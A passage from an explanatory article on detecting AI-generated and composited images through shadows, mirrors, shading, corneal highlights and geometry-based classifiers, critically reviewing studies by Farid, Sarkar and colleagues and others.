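To explain why mirrors are so much harder than shadows, Farid suggests that the training images contained fewer mirrors. *Fill My Mirror* (Basson, Vainer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to mirrors having no appearance of their own. If the viewing angle changes by 5 degrees, a brick wall looks nearly the same, but a mirror shows something quite different. A generator can learn what bricks look like from many photographs, whereas the right content for a mirror depends on the particular room and the camera's position. Both explanations could be true, and neither paper tests them against each other.

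Basson and colleagues also tested newer models by blanking out the mirrors in 50 real photographs and asking each model to fill them in. FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit often produced attractive reflections with furniture in the wrong place or facing the wrong way, and in one picture the competing models got a door's colour or position wrong. The researchers' own method did better by estimating the room's 3D shape and projecting the visible part into the mirror before the generator filled in the rest.

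This task is stricter than Farid's because the room already exists and the reflection has to fit it. Basson and colleagues point out that a model that generates the whole picture can produce a scene in which the reflection is easy to render. Their results are therefore better evidence about mirrors edited into photographs than about fully generated images.

Farid was still using the shadow test in 2025, when he analysed a generated picture of four supposed hostages in a TED talk. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) reports that the picture's shadows were physically impossible. Farid chose the picture as a demonstration, so it doesn't indicate how often newer generators make this error.

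### When the tests don't apply

A room with several lamps is the most obvious problem for the shadow test. If two lamps light the same object, it usually has two shadows, so the analyst can see that there is more than one light. Mistakes are more likely when each lamp lights a different part of the room, because every object then has one shadow and the lines conflict even though the photograph is genuine. Farid therefore limits the test to regions that clearly share a light. This is a serious restriction for interiors that may be generated, because the analyst doesn't yet know whether the picture is real, and so whether there were any lamps outside the frame.

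Soft shadows are hard to analyse because they have no exact edge. A large window lights the ground from many directions, so a shadow darkens gradually as an object blocks more of the window. Even the sun is about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow 5 metres from the object casting it is blurred over nearly 5 centimetres. An analyst can allow for this by drawing wider wedges. Kee and colleagues expect their approach to extend to large lights that cast reasonably clear shadows, but under an overcast sky there may be no shadow clear enough to mark.

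As with vanishing points, small marking errors matter most when the lines are nearly parallel, which happens here when the light is almost directly to the side. Wedges are safer in that case because they already include the uncertainty.

In a curved mirror, the lines from objects to their reflections don't share a vanishing point, because the direction perpendicular to the glass changes across the surface. If the mirror's shape is known, an analyst can sometimes correct for the curvature. *Reflections of Reality in Jan van Eyck and Robert Campin* describes doing this for convex mirrors in two early Netherlandish paintings to produce a second view of each room from the back. This takes far more modelling than drawing a few lines, and a generated mirror may have no consistent shape to model.

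An analyst can handle several flat mirrors by treating each one separately, since mirrors that face different ways have different vanishing points. Reflections of reflections need more care because, after two bounces between mirrors at an angle, the reflected image is a rotated copy of the object, and the lines connecting points on the object to their reflections are generally not parallel.

An analyst again needs at least three lines, preferably from different objects, and many pictures don't have enough matching points to draw them. Mirrors provide especially few because they mostly show what the camera can't see directly, such as the back of a toy whose front faces the lens. In the computer-generated test scenes that Basson and colleagues used, only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average showed something also visible elsewhere in the picture, so the rest could have shown almost anything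 without contradicting the visible room.

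## Shading and the direction of light

A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, so an analyst can often estimate the light's direction from shading, even in a picture with no usable shadows or mirrors. The analyst can then compare the estimates from two objects to check whether the same light fell on both.

### One light on a matte ball

The simplest model gives the brightness I of a point on a matte surface as

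I = L · N + A

N is the surface normal, with length 1. L points towards the light, and its length combines the strength of the light with the share of light that the material reflects. A is the ambient light, which reaches every part of the surface equally. L · N shrinks as the surface turns away from the light and reaches zero at 90 degrees. Beyond that angle the surface receives only A, so the formula covers only the side facing the light. It also assumes that the light is distant, the material is uniform, and no part of the object shades another.

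The unknowns are A and the three components of L, so four brightness readings are enough to solve for them if the analyst knows the normals. In this example of a grey ball, each normal's three numbers measure how far the surface faces right, up and towards the camera.

| Point on the ball | Normal | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0, 1) | 120 |
| Right | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 130 |
| Left | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 70 |
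| Top | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 160 |

Subtracting the left reading from the right one gives 1.2Lₓ = 60, so Lₓ is 50. Adding the same two readings gives 1.6L_z + 2A = 200, and the centre reading gives L_z + A = 120, so L_z is 100 and A is 20. The top reading then gives L_y = 100. The light therefore comes from the direction (50, 100, 100), which is above the ball, slightly to the right, and on the camera's side.

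If a stain darkens the left reading from 70 to 60, the same steps give L ≈ (58, 108, 125) and A = −5. The direction moves by only about 4 degrees, but the component towards the camera grows by a quarter and the ambient light becomes negative, which is impossible. These last two unknowns are hard to separate because all four points largely face the camera, so extra light from the camera's side brightens them almost equally, just as extra ambient light would.

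### Nine numbers for more complicated lighting

A garden receives light from the sun, the sky and the grass, so a single L cannot describe it. The lighting environment, the light arriving at a point from all directions, can have any amount of detail. To summarise it, analysts use spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions on the sphere that they add together in different proportions. The first nine belong to three orders. Apart from fixed constants, they are simple functions of the normal (x, y, z):

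| Order | Functions | Lighting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Equal light from every direction |
| 1 | x, y, z | More light from one side than from the opposite side |
| 2 | xy, yz, xz, 3z² − 1, x² − y² | Finer patterns, such as light from two opposite sides at once |

If Y stands for these functions with their constants, and l for the amount of each one in the lighting, the brightness of a matte surface is

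I = π l₀₀Y₀₀ + (2π/3) Σ l₁ₘY₁ₘ + (π/4) Σ l₂ₘY₂ₘ

The sums run over the three first-order functions and the five second-order ones. The zeroth- and first-order terms together have the same form as L · N + A. The multipliers decrease from π to 2π/3 to π/4 because each point on a matte surface collects light from half of all directions, which blurs fine detail.

Nine numbers are enough because this blur is so strong. In 2001 Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan calculated that the first three orders hold 99% of the blurring function's energy. In a companion paper, they found that nine coefficients reproduce the light falling on a surface with an average error of 1%. The blur also limits forensic analysis, because investigators cannot learn anything about the lighting from matte shading beyond those nine numbers. Two different arrangements of lamps can share them, so matching coefficients don't prove that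 two objects stood under the same light.

The estimation problem is linear, because each brightness reading is a weighted sum of the nine unknowns and the normal supplies the weights. With p readings, the equations are

M l = b

where l holds the nine coefficients, b holds the p readings, and each row of the p × 9 matrix M holds the weights for one point. Nine points could be enough, but an analyst normally uses thousands, and noise means that no l fits them all exactly. Least squares finds the l that minimises the sum of the squared brightness errors:

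l = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb

A sphere is ideal for this calculation because the position of a pixel determines the normal there. On a ball with a radius of 100 pixels, a point 60 pixels to the right of the centre has the normal (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first two numbers are the distances right and up from the centre divided by the radius, and the third is set so that the normal has length 1.

### Using only an outline

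Most objects have no such simple shape, but an analyst can still find normals along the outline. A smooth object's surface turns out of sight there, so its normal points sideways in the image and z is zero. Five of the nine functions don't depend on z, and the other four either vanish or become constant. If φ is the angle of the outline's normal in the image, the brightness along the outline is

I = c₀ + c₁ cos φ + c₂ sin φ + c₃ cos 2φ + c₄ sin 2φ

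which is again linear in the five unknowns. This method, which Johnson and Farid introduced in 2007, gives the light's direction in the image plane but not whether the light was in front of the object or behind it.

In *Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments* (2016), Riess, Unberath and colleagues estimated the direction of light from the outlines of people in 30 photographs. Ten people stood with their backs to a wall while a lamp shone from the side, from overhead or from halfway between. The researchers marked parts of each outline that showed one material, such as a sleeve, leaving out folds and shaded areas. The median error was 10.7 degrees, which is optimistic because they kept only the outline that gave the most accurate estimate for each photograph. Since each estimate may be off by about that much, a difference of 15 degrees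 between two people in a picture is weak evidence that they were lit differently. In a composite the researchers use as an illustration, the lighting on the two people differed by about 42 degrees.

### Farid's garden spheres

Farid applied the full nine-coefficient method to DALL·E 2 in 2022, using spheres because their normals are easy to find. He analysed 50 generated images of a concrete sphere in a garden and 50 photographs, mostly from garden-supply stores, that he found by searching the web for the same thing. He left out spheres that were partly hidden, cut off by the frame or noticeably uneven.

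Farid marked a rough centre and radius on each sphere. Starting from that circle, a program alternated between estimating which edge pixels belonged to the sphere's boundary and refitting the circle to them, until the circle changed by less than half a pixel. Farid then filtered out some of the concrete's texture and solved for the nine coefficients. Dividing by the zeroth-order coefficient removed differences in overall brightness and left eight numbers for each sphere.

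The medians of these numbers were similar for the generated and photographed spheres, with an R² of 0.80. (R² is the square of the correlation, and a value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line.) Light generally came from above and from behind the camera, a convention of photography that DALL·E 2 had evidently learned. Photographers usually prefer this direction because a subject with the light behind it turns into a silhouette.

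The largest difference was in the second-order coefficient for light from the front and back at once. Its median was 0.09 for the generated spheres and −0.13 for the photographed ones. If the other coefficients stayed the same, this gap would brighten the middle of a sphere relative to its rim by about 18% of the brightness from the zeroth-order term. Farid considers the pattern somewhat unnatural, but he doesn't report how well it would separate individual generated images from photographs.

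The lighting also varied more among the generated spheres. Some of that difference may reflect the choice of photographs, because shops tend to photograph their goods in similar ways. But the difference led Farid to ask whether the lighting also varied within a single image.

For this second test he generated ten images of gardens with grey matte spheres on the ground. He estimated the lighting on five spheres in each image and compared every pair within the image, for a total of 100 pairs. He kept the zeroth-order coefficient this time, since distant light should be equally strong on every sphere. The R² between paired spheres was 0.54 for order zero, 0.69 for order one and 0.65 for order two.

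Farid concludes that lighting matches less closely within an image than between generated and photographed images, where R² was 0.80. But that figure isn't really comparable with the lower ones found within images, because it comes from medians over 50 images, which average out most of the noise, while the lower figures come from individual spheres.

More seriously, Farid had no control photographs of several spheres. Real spheres in a garden wouldn't have identical coefficients either, since one may stand beside a white wall and another under a shrub. R² also depends on how much the lighting varies between images, so the same disagreement between neighbouring spheres produces a lower R² if all ten gardens have similar light. The test therefore doesn't show how much more the coefficients scatter in DALL·E 2 images than in photographs.

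The front-back coefficients agreed least between spheres. Farid notes that this fits the front-back bias in his first test, but the shape of a ball could also explain it. A camera sees only the half of the ball where z, the front-back coordinate, is between 0 and 1, while x and y can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Over that half, z and z² have a correlation of 0.98, so least squares can barely separate the first-order front-back term from the second-order one. Random errors in the brightness readings therefore cause about four times as much error in the first-order front-back coefficient as in the left-right one. Photographed spheres would probably agree least in these coefficients too.

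A light probe is an object whose shading reveals the lighting. Giroux and colleagues used light probes in their 2026 benchmark.

### Lighting on faces

Many disputed pictures contain faces, and a program can fit a 3D model to a face from a single photograph. The fitted model provides the surface normals. Kee and Farid used this approach in *Exposing digital forgeries from 3-D lighting environments* to detect composites of people. *DiffusionRig* (2023) describes off-the-shelf programs, such as DECA, that estimate a face's shape, expression, head pose and spherical-harmonic lighting together. A face rendered from these estimates looks computer-generated, so the fitted model must miss some of what makes a real face look real.

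In *A Geometric and Photometric Exploration of GAN and Diffusion Synthesized Faces*, Boháček and Farid (2023) fitted 3D models to a varied set of real faces, GAN faces and diffusion faces. They estimated the lighting environment from each model and compared the groups. They also examined the eyes and mouth in two dimensions, because generators have traditionally had trouble with both.

In this study, diffusion faces deviated from real ones in their nine lighting values, while GAN faces hardly did. Farid's summary doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that face GANs are usually trained on a narrow collection of portraits and reproduce the lighting in them, while general-purpose diffusion models are trained on pictures of every kind. If so, the result may depend more on the training pictures than on the type of network.

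A difference between groups also doesn't show whether a particular portrait is fake. Photographers sometimes light a face from below or from one side for effect, so an analyst would need to know how often real portraits have lighting as unusual as the disputed one's. Farid's summary gives no error rate for judging individual portraits.

Comparing two people in one picture avoids this problem, because both should have the same lighting, however unusual it is. Farid reports relatively large lighting differences between neighbouring faces or objects in diffusion images, which viewers don't always notice. He cites the study with the garden spheres for this, so the missing control matters here as well.

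He expects forgers to find these differences hard to fix, even if they know about them, because shading depends on how light meets a three-dimensional shape, while most photo editing happens in two dimensions. Fitting the models takes time and can require manual work, so the method is unsuitable for checking large numbers of pictures.

### When shading misleads

A pale ball in dim light can look like a dark ball in strong light. A material that reflects 40% of the light needs twice as much light as one that reflects 80% to reach the same brightness. The picture records only the product of reflectance and light, so an analyst can't safely compare the strength of the light on two objects. Farid suggests that differences in the spheres' surfaces may explain why their zeroth-order coefficients matched poorly.

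This ambiguity doesn't affect the estimated direction if the whole object reflects light equally, but it does if the material changes partway across the object. In one photograph, Riess and colleagues lit a man in a black T-shirt from the upper right. When they combined the outline of his shirt with that of his bare arms, the method put the light at the lower right, because it treated the black cloth as skin in shade. Across the 30 photographs, mixing materials raised the median error from 10.7 to 40.2 degrees.

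They largely corrected this by comparing the brightness of two materials where they face the same way. If a patch of skin facing right has a brightness of 120 and a patch of shirt facing right has 30, the program multiplies all the shirt's readings by 4. The median error fell to 12.6 degrees. The correction can't work if the two materials never face in similar directions.

The range of normals matters as much as their accuracy. The same researchers photographed a blue sweater on three parts of a person's body, with the light at 44 degrees each time. Using only the sweater's outline, they estimated 74, 85 and 33 degrees. When they pooled the readings from all three, which covered a much wider range of directions, they estimated 43 degrees. A generated picture of someone half hidden behind a desk might therefore seem to have inconsistent lighting only because too little of the outline is visible.

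Nearby lamps violate the assumption that light arrives from the same direction everywhere, which is a problem for shading analysis but not for the shadow test. With a lamp 1.5 metres away, the direction changes by about 9.5 degrees between the middle of the body and a point 25 centimetres to the side. Two people on opposite sides of a lamp are lit from opposite directions, so their shading will conflict even in a genuine photograph.

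Shiny surfaces don't fit the matte model because their brightness depends on the positions of both the camera and the light. Riess and colleagues therefore advise leaving out hair, beards and metal.

### Highlights in the eyes

On the eye, shine is useful. The cornea, the clear front of the eye, acts as a small curved mirror, and a lamp or window appears in it as a bright spot called a specular highlight. Johnson and Farid used these spots as light probes in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Specular Highlights on the Eye* (2007). If V is the direction from the eye to the camera and N is the normal at the highlight, both with length 1, the direction of the light is

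L = 2(V · N)N − V

The law of reflection gives the direction of the light from its highlight on the eye. If the cornea tilts 15 degrees away from the camera at the highlight, the light is 30 degrees away from the camera in the same direction, so any error in the estimated tilt doubles. The cornea has a radius of curvature of about 8 millimetres, and the iris is about 12 millimetres across. If the iris is 20 pixels wide in the picture, misplacing the highlight by one pixel near the centre changes the estimated direction of the light by almost 9 degrees.

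*Eye Specular Highlights Telltales for Digital Forensics* (Saboia, Carvalho and Rocha, 2011) describes how the method finds these directions. An analyst marks the edge of the iris, which is nearly a circle but appears as an ellipse when the eye is turned. The ellipse's shape shows how the eye is turned relative to the camera, and a standard 3D model of the eye gives the normal at the highlight. If the picture shows several people, the program looks for the light position that best fits all their highlights. If the average angular error is still too large at that position, the picture fails the test.

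Johnson and Farid tested the method mainly on computer-rendered eyes. Saboia and colleagues tried it on 60 authentic photographs and 60 composites and found an equal error rate of 48%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 48% of the authentic photographs and missed 48% of the composites, barely better than chance. They reduced the rate to 37% by also comparing the camera positions estimated from each eye and using trained classifiers. Even then, catching 92% of the composites meant wrongly flagging 60% of the authentic photographs. They blame the errors on small or partly covered irises and an unstable estimate of the focal length.

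A test for generated faces can avoid most of this geometry by comparing a person's two eyes. Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, reasoned that both eyes in a portrait see nearly the same scene, so their highlights should have nearly the same shape. Their program finds the iris in each eye, keeps the pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings, and slides one set over the other. It then divides the number of pixels the two highlights share by the number that either one covers, so identical highlights score 1. If highlights of 40 and 50 pixels share 36, for example, the score is 36/54, or 0.67.

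The researchers compared real portraits with faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN released in 2019, all at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The real eyes generally scored higher, and the two groups were clearly separated. In the generated faces, the highlights often differed in number or shape between the two eyes. *How to spot deepfakes?* (Bankhead, 2021), a press release from the researchers' university, reports that the method was 94% effective but doesn't say how many of the errors were false alarms on real people.

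The score is meaningful only if the person faces the camera, the light sources are fairly distant, and both eyes can see all of them. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a lamp close to the face or far off to one side can make a photo of a real person fail the test. Small pictures also lower the score, because a highlight of 3 × 3 pixels in one eye and 3 × 4 in the other gives only 0.75. Since the program slides the highlights together before comparing them, it ignores where each one sits on the eye, which is the information Johnson and Farid used to find the light.

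According to *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), a survey of detection methods, the first GAN faces often had no highlights in the eyes or only a plain white blob, and StyleGAN2 largely corrected this. The mismatch between the two eyes remained, but Hu and colleagues tested only StyleGAN2, so their result doesn't show whether diffusion models produce the same mismatch.

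## Classifiers trained on geometry alone

Most of the tests described so far need a person to match a shadow to the corner that cast it, trace the edge of a counter, or decide which lines were parallel in the scene. This is manageable for one disputed picture but too slow for thousands, which probably helps explain why Farid's tests on cubes and kitchens come without false-alarm rates.

Sarkar and colleagues used existing programs to extract geometric information from each image, then trained networks to tell real images from generated ones using only that information. They rejected hand-drawn perspective lines because they wanted to compare whole populations of images, and that method can't be scaled up.

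### Removing the easy images

The 400,000 indoor photographs showed bedrooms, kitchens, dining rooms and living rooms, and came from LSUN, a standard research collection. The 125,000 outdoor photographs came from two collections used in driving research, Berkeley DeepDrive and Mapillary Vistas. Captioning programs described each photograph, and the researchers gave the descriptions to four open image generators: Kandinsky 3, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF. The researchers trained their main classifiers on Kandinsky 3's images.

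A network can often separate collections like these by texture alone. Sarkar and colleagues therefore began with a pixel classifier, a standard image-recognition network called ResNet-50. It labelled 97.4% of the indoor test images correctly. The researchers then chose their own test images from its failures, which included "unconfident" images, on which it did no better than chance, and "misclassified" images, which it always got wrong.

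These two hard sets contain only 6% of the generated indoor test images and 1.5% of the outdoor ones (1,461 pictures). The pixel classifier does badly on them by design, so beating it there means little, and it is more useful to compare a geometry classifier with chance.

### What the classifiers receive

For the shadow classifier, a detection program finds objects together with their shadows and outputs one silhouette of the objects and one of the shadows. A second ResNet-50 receives only these silhouettes. They contain no colour or brightness but preserve the position, length and shape of each shadow, roughly what an analyst uses in the shadow test.

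Another classifier, also a ResNet-50, receives a perspective field, which a pretrained program estimates from the image. This is a map of the upward direction and the latitude (the angle above or below the horizon) at each pixel. With a level camera and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the upward direction is straight up everywhere, and a pixel 268 pixels above the image centre has a latitude of 15 degrees, because the tangent of 15 degrees is 0.268. If the camera tilts down by 10 degrees, the latitude at the centre becomes −10 degrees and the upward directions fan out towards the top of the picture. In an uncropped photograph without lens distortion, the camera's tilt, roll and focal length determine the whole map.

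For the line classifier, a program called DeepLSD finds straight edges and records their endpoints. Sarkar and colleagues pass these coordinates to PointNet, a network for unordered data. The list contains what an analyst would need to look for vanishing points, but also the number of lines, their lengths and their positions in the frame.

Each of these networks learns whatever differences best separate the real images from the generated ones, without being programmed with the rules of perspective or shadows.

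### Results on the hard images

Sarkar and colleagues report AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97 for the three classifiers. (They give the same range in an earlier version of the paper, whose classifiers trained on SDXL, so it may not describe the later ones exactly.)

On the unconfident images, the line classifier reached 0.82 indoors and the perspective-field classifier reached 0.84 outdoors. On indoor and outdoor scenes combined, the perspective-field and shadow classifiers each reached 0.80. The best result on the misclassified images was 0.82. The researchers trained the classifiers on unfiltered images and tested them on the hard ones, so they expect training on hard images would have improved these scores.

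An AUC of 0.82 is well above chance and strong evidence that real and generated images differ as groups. The classifier is much less useful for judging a single image, because in nearly one in five pairs of a real and a generated image, it rates the real one as more likely to be generated.

The classifiers trained on Kandinsky also worked on images from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, SDXL and PixArt-α, none of which were in the training data. They failed on images from DeepFloyd IF.

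### Overlap between the cues

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether the three classifiers catch the same images by counting how often each one flagged the generated images in SDXL's unconfident set. The totals match the image counts in the earlier version, so these figures are probably for the classifiers trained on SDXL.

| Lines | Perspective field | Shadows | Indoor images | Outdoor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
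| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | 53.7% | 45.4% |
| Flagged | Flagged | Missed | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Flagged | Missed | Flagged | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Flagged | Missed | Missed | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Missed | Flagged | Flagged | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Missed | Flagged | Missed | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Missed | Missed | Flagged | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Indoors, the line and perspective-field classifiers each flagged 87% of the images, while the shadow classifier flagged 65%. The line and perspective-field classifiers tend to succeed on the same images, as expected, since both depend on the camera's perspective. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that shadows complement lines and perspective fields. In one example, a person's shadow looks right but a shelf has faulty perspective, and only the perspective-field classifier flagged the image. In another, the perspective looks fine but two chairs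 cast shadows from different lights, and the shadow classifier flagged the image while the perspective-field classifier didn't.

The table suggests that shadows add less than these examples imply. The shadow classifier caught 68% of the indoor images that both other classifiers had flagged, but only 40% of those that both had missed. Adding shadows raises the share of indoor images flagged by at least one classifier from 96.3% to 97.8%.

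The table also covers only generated images. Treating a picture as fake whenever any of the three classifiers flags it combines their false alarms as well as their detections, and the number of false alarms can't be calculated from these counts.

### Unusual geometry and impossible geometry

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators don't fully reproduce the projective geometry of real images. Their classifiers show that generated images have different geometric features, but those differences don't have to be errors in perspective. If every real photograph in a collection were taken with the camera tilted slightly down and every generated image had a level view, a perspective-field classifier could separate them perfectly, even though the perspective in every image was correct.

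A dataset confound is a difference between the real and generated collections that lets a classifier succeed without detecting what the researcher intended. Confounds are common in image detection. For example, if the real images are small compressed files and the generated ones are large and uncompressed, a network may learn to recognise compression.

In the earlier version of the study, an off-the-shelf detector recognised none of the SDXL images, but a simple model using only each image's colour histogram (how much of each colour it contains) removed about 90% of the dataset. A simple difference such as a preference for certain colours can therefore carry a lot of information, even though it isn't a physical error.

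Pixel classifiers can also learn differences that mislead them on other generators. Sarkar and colleagues trained one on PixArt-α's outdoor scenes, and its AUC on SDXL's outdoor scenes was 0.23, which means it usually rated an SDXL image as more likely to be real than a photograph.

The outdoor photographs are the biggest concern for the geometry classifiers. Berkeley DeepDrive consists of footage from cameras inside cars, and the cameras face down the road from about the same height. An image generator given a caption about cars on a city street may draw the street from the pavement or from above. The generated image would then have a different horizon and line pattern from the footage, though both could be physically possible.

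Sarkar and colleagues found that the average latitude in an image is distributed differently for real and generated images. They interpret this as a sign of "minor spatial inconsistencies", but average latitude depends largely on how far the camera is tilted.

Very simple statistics, including the number and average length of the lines and the number of objects with shadows, also separated the images to some extent, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75. None of these statistics can detect a misplaced vanishing point or a shadow that points the wrong way. The full classifiers reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.98 on the same images. They may have done better because they detect real geometric errors, or because they learned more complicated patterns that the simple statistics don't capture.

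Texture can also affect the result indirectly, because the programs that extract the geometry receive pixels even though the geometry classifiers don't. If a generator draws slightly soft edges, DeepLSD may find fewer or shorter lines, and the line classifier can use that difference. Testing on images that defeat the pixel classifier reduces this risk, but it only rules out the traces its network had learned to use.

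### How far the researchers' answers go

The study has three safeguards against these problems: matched captions, recent photographs and saliency maps.

Matched captions ensure that the real and generated collections show similar subjects, so a classifier can't tell them apart just because one has more kitchens. But captions rarely mention the camera's height, tilt or focal length, so matching captions does little to match these.

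Sarkar and colleagues collected 500 indoor and 500 outdoor photographs from social media and other websites, dated between May 2023 and March 2024. These recent photographs are a stronger test because a classifier that had only learned the quirks of LSUN or of cameras in cars should do badly on them. The table gives the AUCs of the Kandinsky-trained classifiers for distinguishing generated images from these photographs.

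| Scenes | Generator | Shadows | Perspective field | Lines | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | SDXL | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Indoor | PixArt-α | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Indoor | DeepFloyd IF | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Outdoor | SDXL | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Outdoor | PixArt-α | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Outdoor | DeepFloyd IF | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

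The classifiers still work well on indoor images from SDXL and PixArt-α, so they must have learned more than the peculiarities of LSUN. They are much weaker on outdoor images, especially those from SDXL. This may be because they partly learned to recognise driving photographs, or because street scenes are harder. Even indoors, the classifiers may be relying on camera viewpoint, since a generator may often produce viewpoints that people with phones seldom choose.

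The pixel classifier also did better than every geometry classifier in all of these tests, and in three more that combined indoor and outdoor scenes. Geometry classifiers therefore do better only on images chosen for being hard to classify by their pixels. They could be useful alongside a pixel classifier, but these results give no reason to use them alone.

The results for DeepFloyd IF don't fit well with the view that the classifiers detect broken perspective in general, because such a classifier should work on any generator that breaks perspective. In the earlier version, Sarkar and colleagues suggested that DeepFloyd's images have less geometric distortion. But they later found that a classifier trained on DeepFloyd's images detects them reliably and does poorly on images from other generators. DeepFloyd's images evidently differ from photographs, but not in the same way as Kandinsky's.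 The generators might break perspective in different ways, or each might produce its own patterns that don't violate perspective.

Of the three generators, PixArt-α is the easiest for the pixel classifier to detect and DeepFloyd the hardest. The order is the same for the geometry classifiers, apart from one tie. The geometry classifiers could be partly responding to the same traces as the pixel classifier, or PixArt-α could be the least realistic of the three in every respect.

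The third safeguard uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a network's decision. In the examples Sarkar and colleagues show, the highlights often fall on visible errors, such as a coffee table's shadow pointing the wrong way or cars with conflicting shadows. This is the most direct evidence that the classifiers respond to violations.

However, the researchers chose the examples and didn't count how often a highlight coincides with a measured error. They describe one highlighted chair shadow as "difficult to check but plausible". A highlight on a ceiling could also mean only that ceilings look different in the two collections.

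The shadow classifier also flagged composites from another paper and highlighted shadows that fall in the wrong direction. Camera habits explain this result less easily, because a composite's background is normally a real photograph. However, there are only a few examples.

The classifiers probably detect some genuine violations, particularly indoors, but the study doesn't show how much of their performance depends on these violations. Sarkar and colleagues speculate that generators will need a new structure, not just more training images, to get the geometry right. Their speculation depends on the errors being real and widespread, which the AUCs can't establish.

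### Letting a language model choose the check

More recent detectors combine these tools with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *ClueAegis* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step detector. The model first examines a picture and selects one of 12 checks, which include lighting, shadows, anatomy, text and pixel texture. It then receives instructions for that check, sometimes with the output of a specialised tool, and decides whether the picture is real.

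The shadow check uses a tool that outlines objects and their shadows. The lighting check uses DeepLSD, the line detector that Sarkar and colleagues used for perspective. The model is instructed to compare the line map with the original picture for the direction and intensity of the light, highlights and reflections. DeepLSD is an odd choice for this check because line segments contain no information about brightness.

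Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 120,000 images, with about 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each check. They used Qwen3-VL, a larger vision-language model, to select the generated images for each check based on whether the check could expose them. After training on 96,000 of the images, ClueAegis correctly classified 99.8% of the images for the lighting check and 99.7% of those for the shadow check.

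An ordinary pixel classifier trained on the same images also scored high, at 94.2% and 93.0%, so most of the images in these groups can be classified without any explicit check of lighting or shadows.

The results of two other detectors, AIGI-Holmes and Ivy-xDetector, suggest a dataset confound. Cao and colleagues didn't retrain these detectors, which had an accuracy of about 51% and an F1 score of about 67% on both groups. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that are flagged. With equal numbers of real and generated images, these figures imply that the detectors flagged nearly every fake and more than 95% of the real photographs. The same detectors were 91% and 95% accurate on the group for common-sense errors.

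The real photographs in the lighting and shadow groups must therefore have some unusual feature that the other groups lack. Sarkar and colleagues' dataset is one of the benchmark's sources, so some of the benchmark's differences may come from it.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the checks contribute. Averaged over three benchmarks, the untrained model was 57.8% accurate without the checks and only 60.0% accurate with them. Training raised accuracy to 89.8% without the checks and 96.4% with them, and a final stage of reinforcement learning brought it to 97.5%. The checks therefore help a trained model, but these figures cover all 12 together and don't show how much the lighting or shadow check adds.

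### Physical rules and rendering shortcuts

One way to avoid camera habits is to compare two versions of the same scene that differ only in a physical error. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a benchmark of 5,500 rendered images. It has 500 simple scenes containing objects such as spheres and boxes, each with one correct image and ten faulty ones. The faults include a shadow in the wrong direction, a missing reflection and an object floating above the floor.

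The researchers trained three open vision-language models on 300 of the scenes to classify each image as clean or as having one of ten faults. The main score is the F1 averaged over these 11 classes. On new scenes of the same kind, the models scored between 64.0% and 67.8%, while people scored 82.0% on a sample of the images.

These scores could still come from shortcuts, because inserting a fault can leave traces such as a faint edge around a pasted shadow. Esfahani and colleagues therefore tested one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on two more sets. On the first, which had new shapes, materials and lighting, its score fell from 64.0% to 52.4%. The second looked like the training scenes, but the researchers made its faults with a different method. For example, changing the lighting or transferring a shadow from another render can each make a shadow point the wrong way, and the model had trained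 on only one of these methods.

The score fell to 40.8% on that second set. The set contained the same kinds of physical errors, so a model that had learned the rules should have done about as well as before. Much of its earlier success must have depended on how the researchers had made the errors. The model did better at the easier task of detecting whether anything was wrong, but that score also fell, from 94.8% to 77.9%.

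In an earlier pilot, LLaVA correctly named every missing cast shadow and 98% of missing contact shadows (the dark area where an object touches the floor). The researchers warn that removing a contact shadow can leave a bright rim, which may have made that fault easier to recognise. The model did much worse on the two faults closest to those Farid looks for in generated images. It named only 12% of the shadows that pointed the wrong way, and none of the cases in which an object's shading and shadow implied different lighting. It may have noticed some of these faults but misnamed them, since several categories are similar.

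The result doesn't transfer directly to Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers, which receive silhouettes, maps and lines instead of whole pictures, but the same experimental design would suit them. A researcher could render a room twice with the same camera, once correctly and once with the counter turned so that its edges converge off the floor's vanishing line, and check whether the line classifier gives the faulty version a higher score.

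Esfahani and colleagues also tested LLaVA on PICABench, a set of questions about physical realism in edited images. After training only on the rendered scenes, the model answered 38.6% of the questions correctly. Adding 20,000 examples of edited images to its training raised its score to 49.1%.

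## Whether newer image generators still make these errors

After finding errors in DALL·E 2's images, Farid thought it might be just "a matter of time" before generators learned full perspective consistency, because larger generators were producing more realistic pictures. Google's Parti, for example, had improved a great deal when its developers increased it from 350 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) to 20 billion. He left open whether larger models would do better on lighting.

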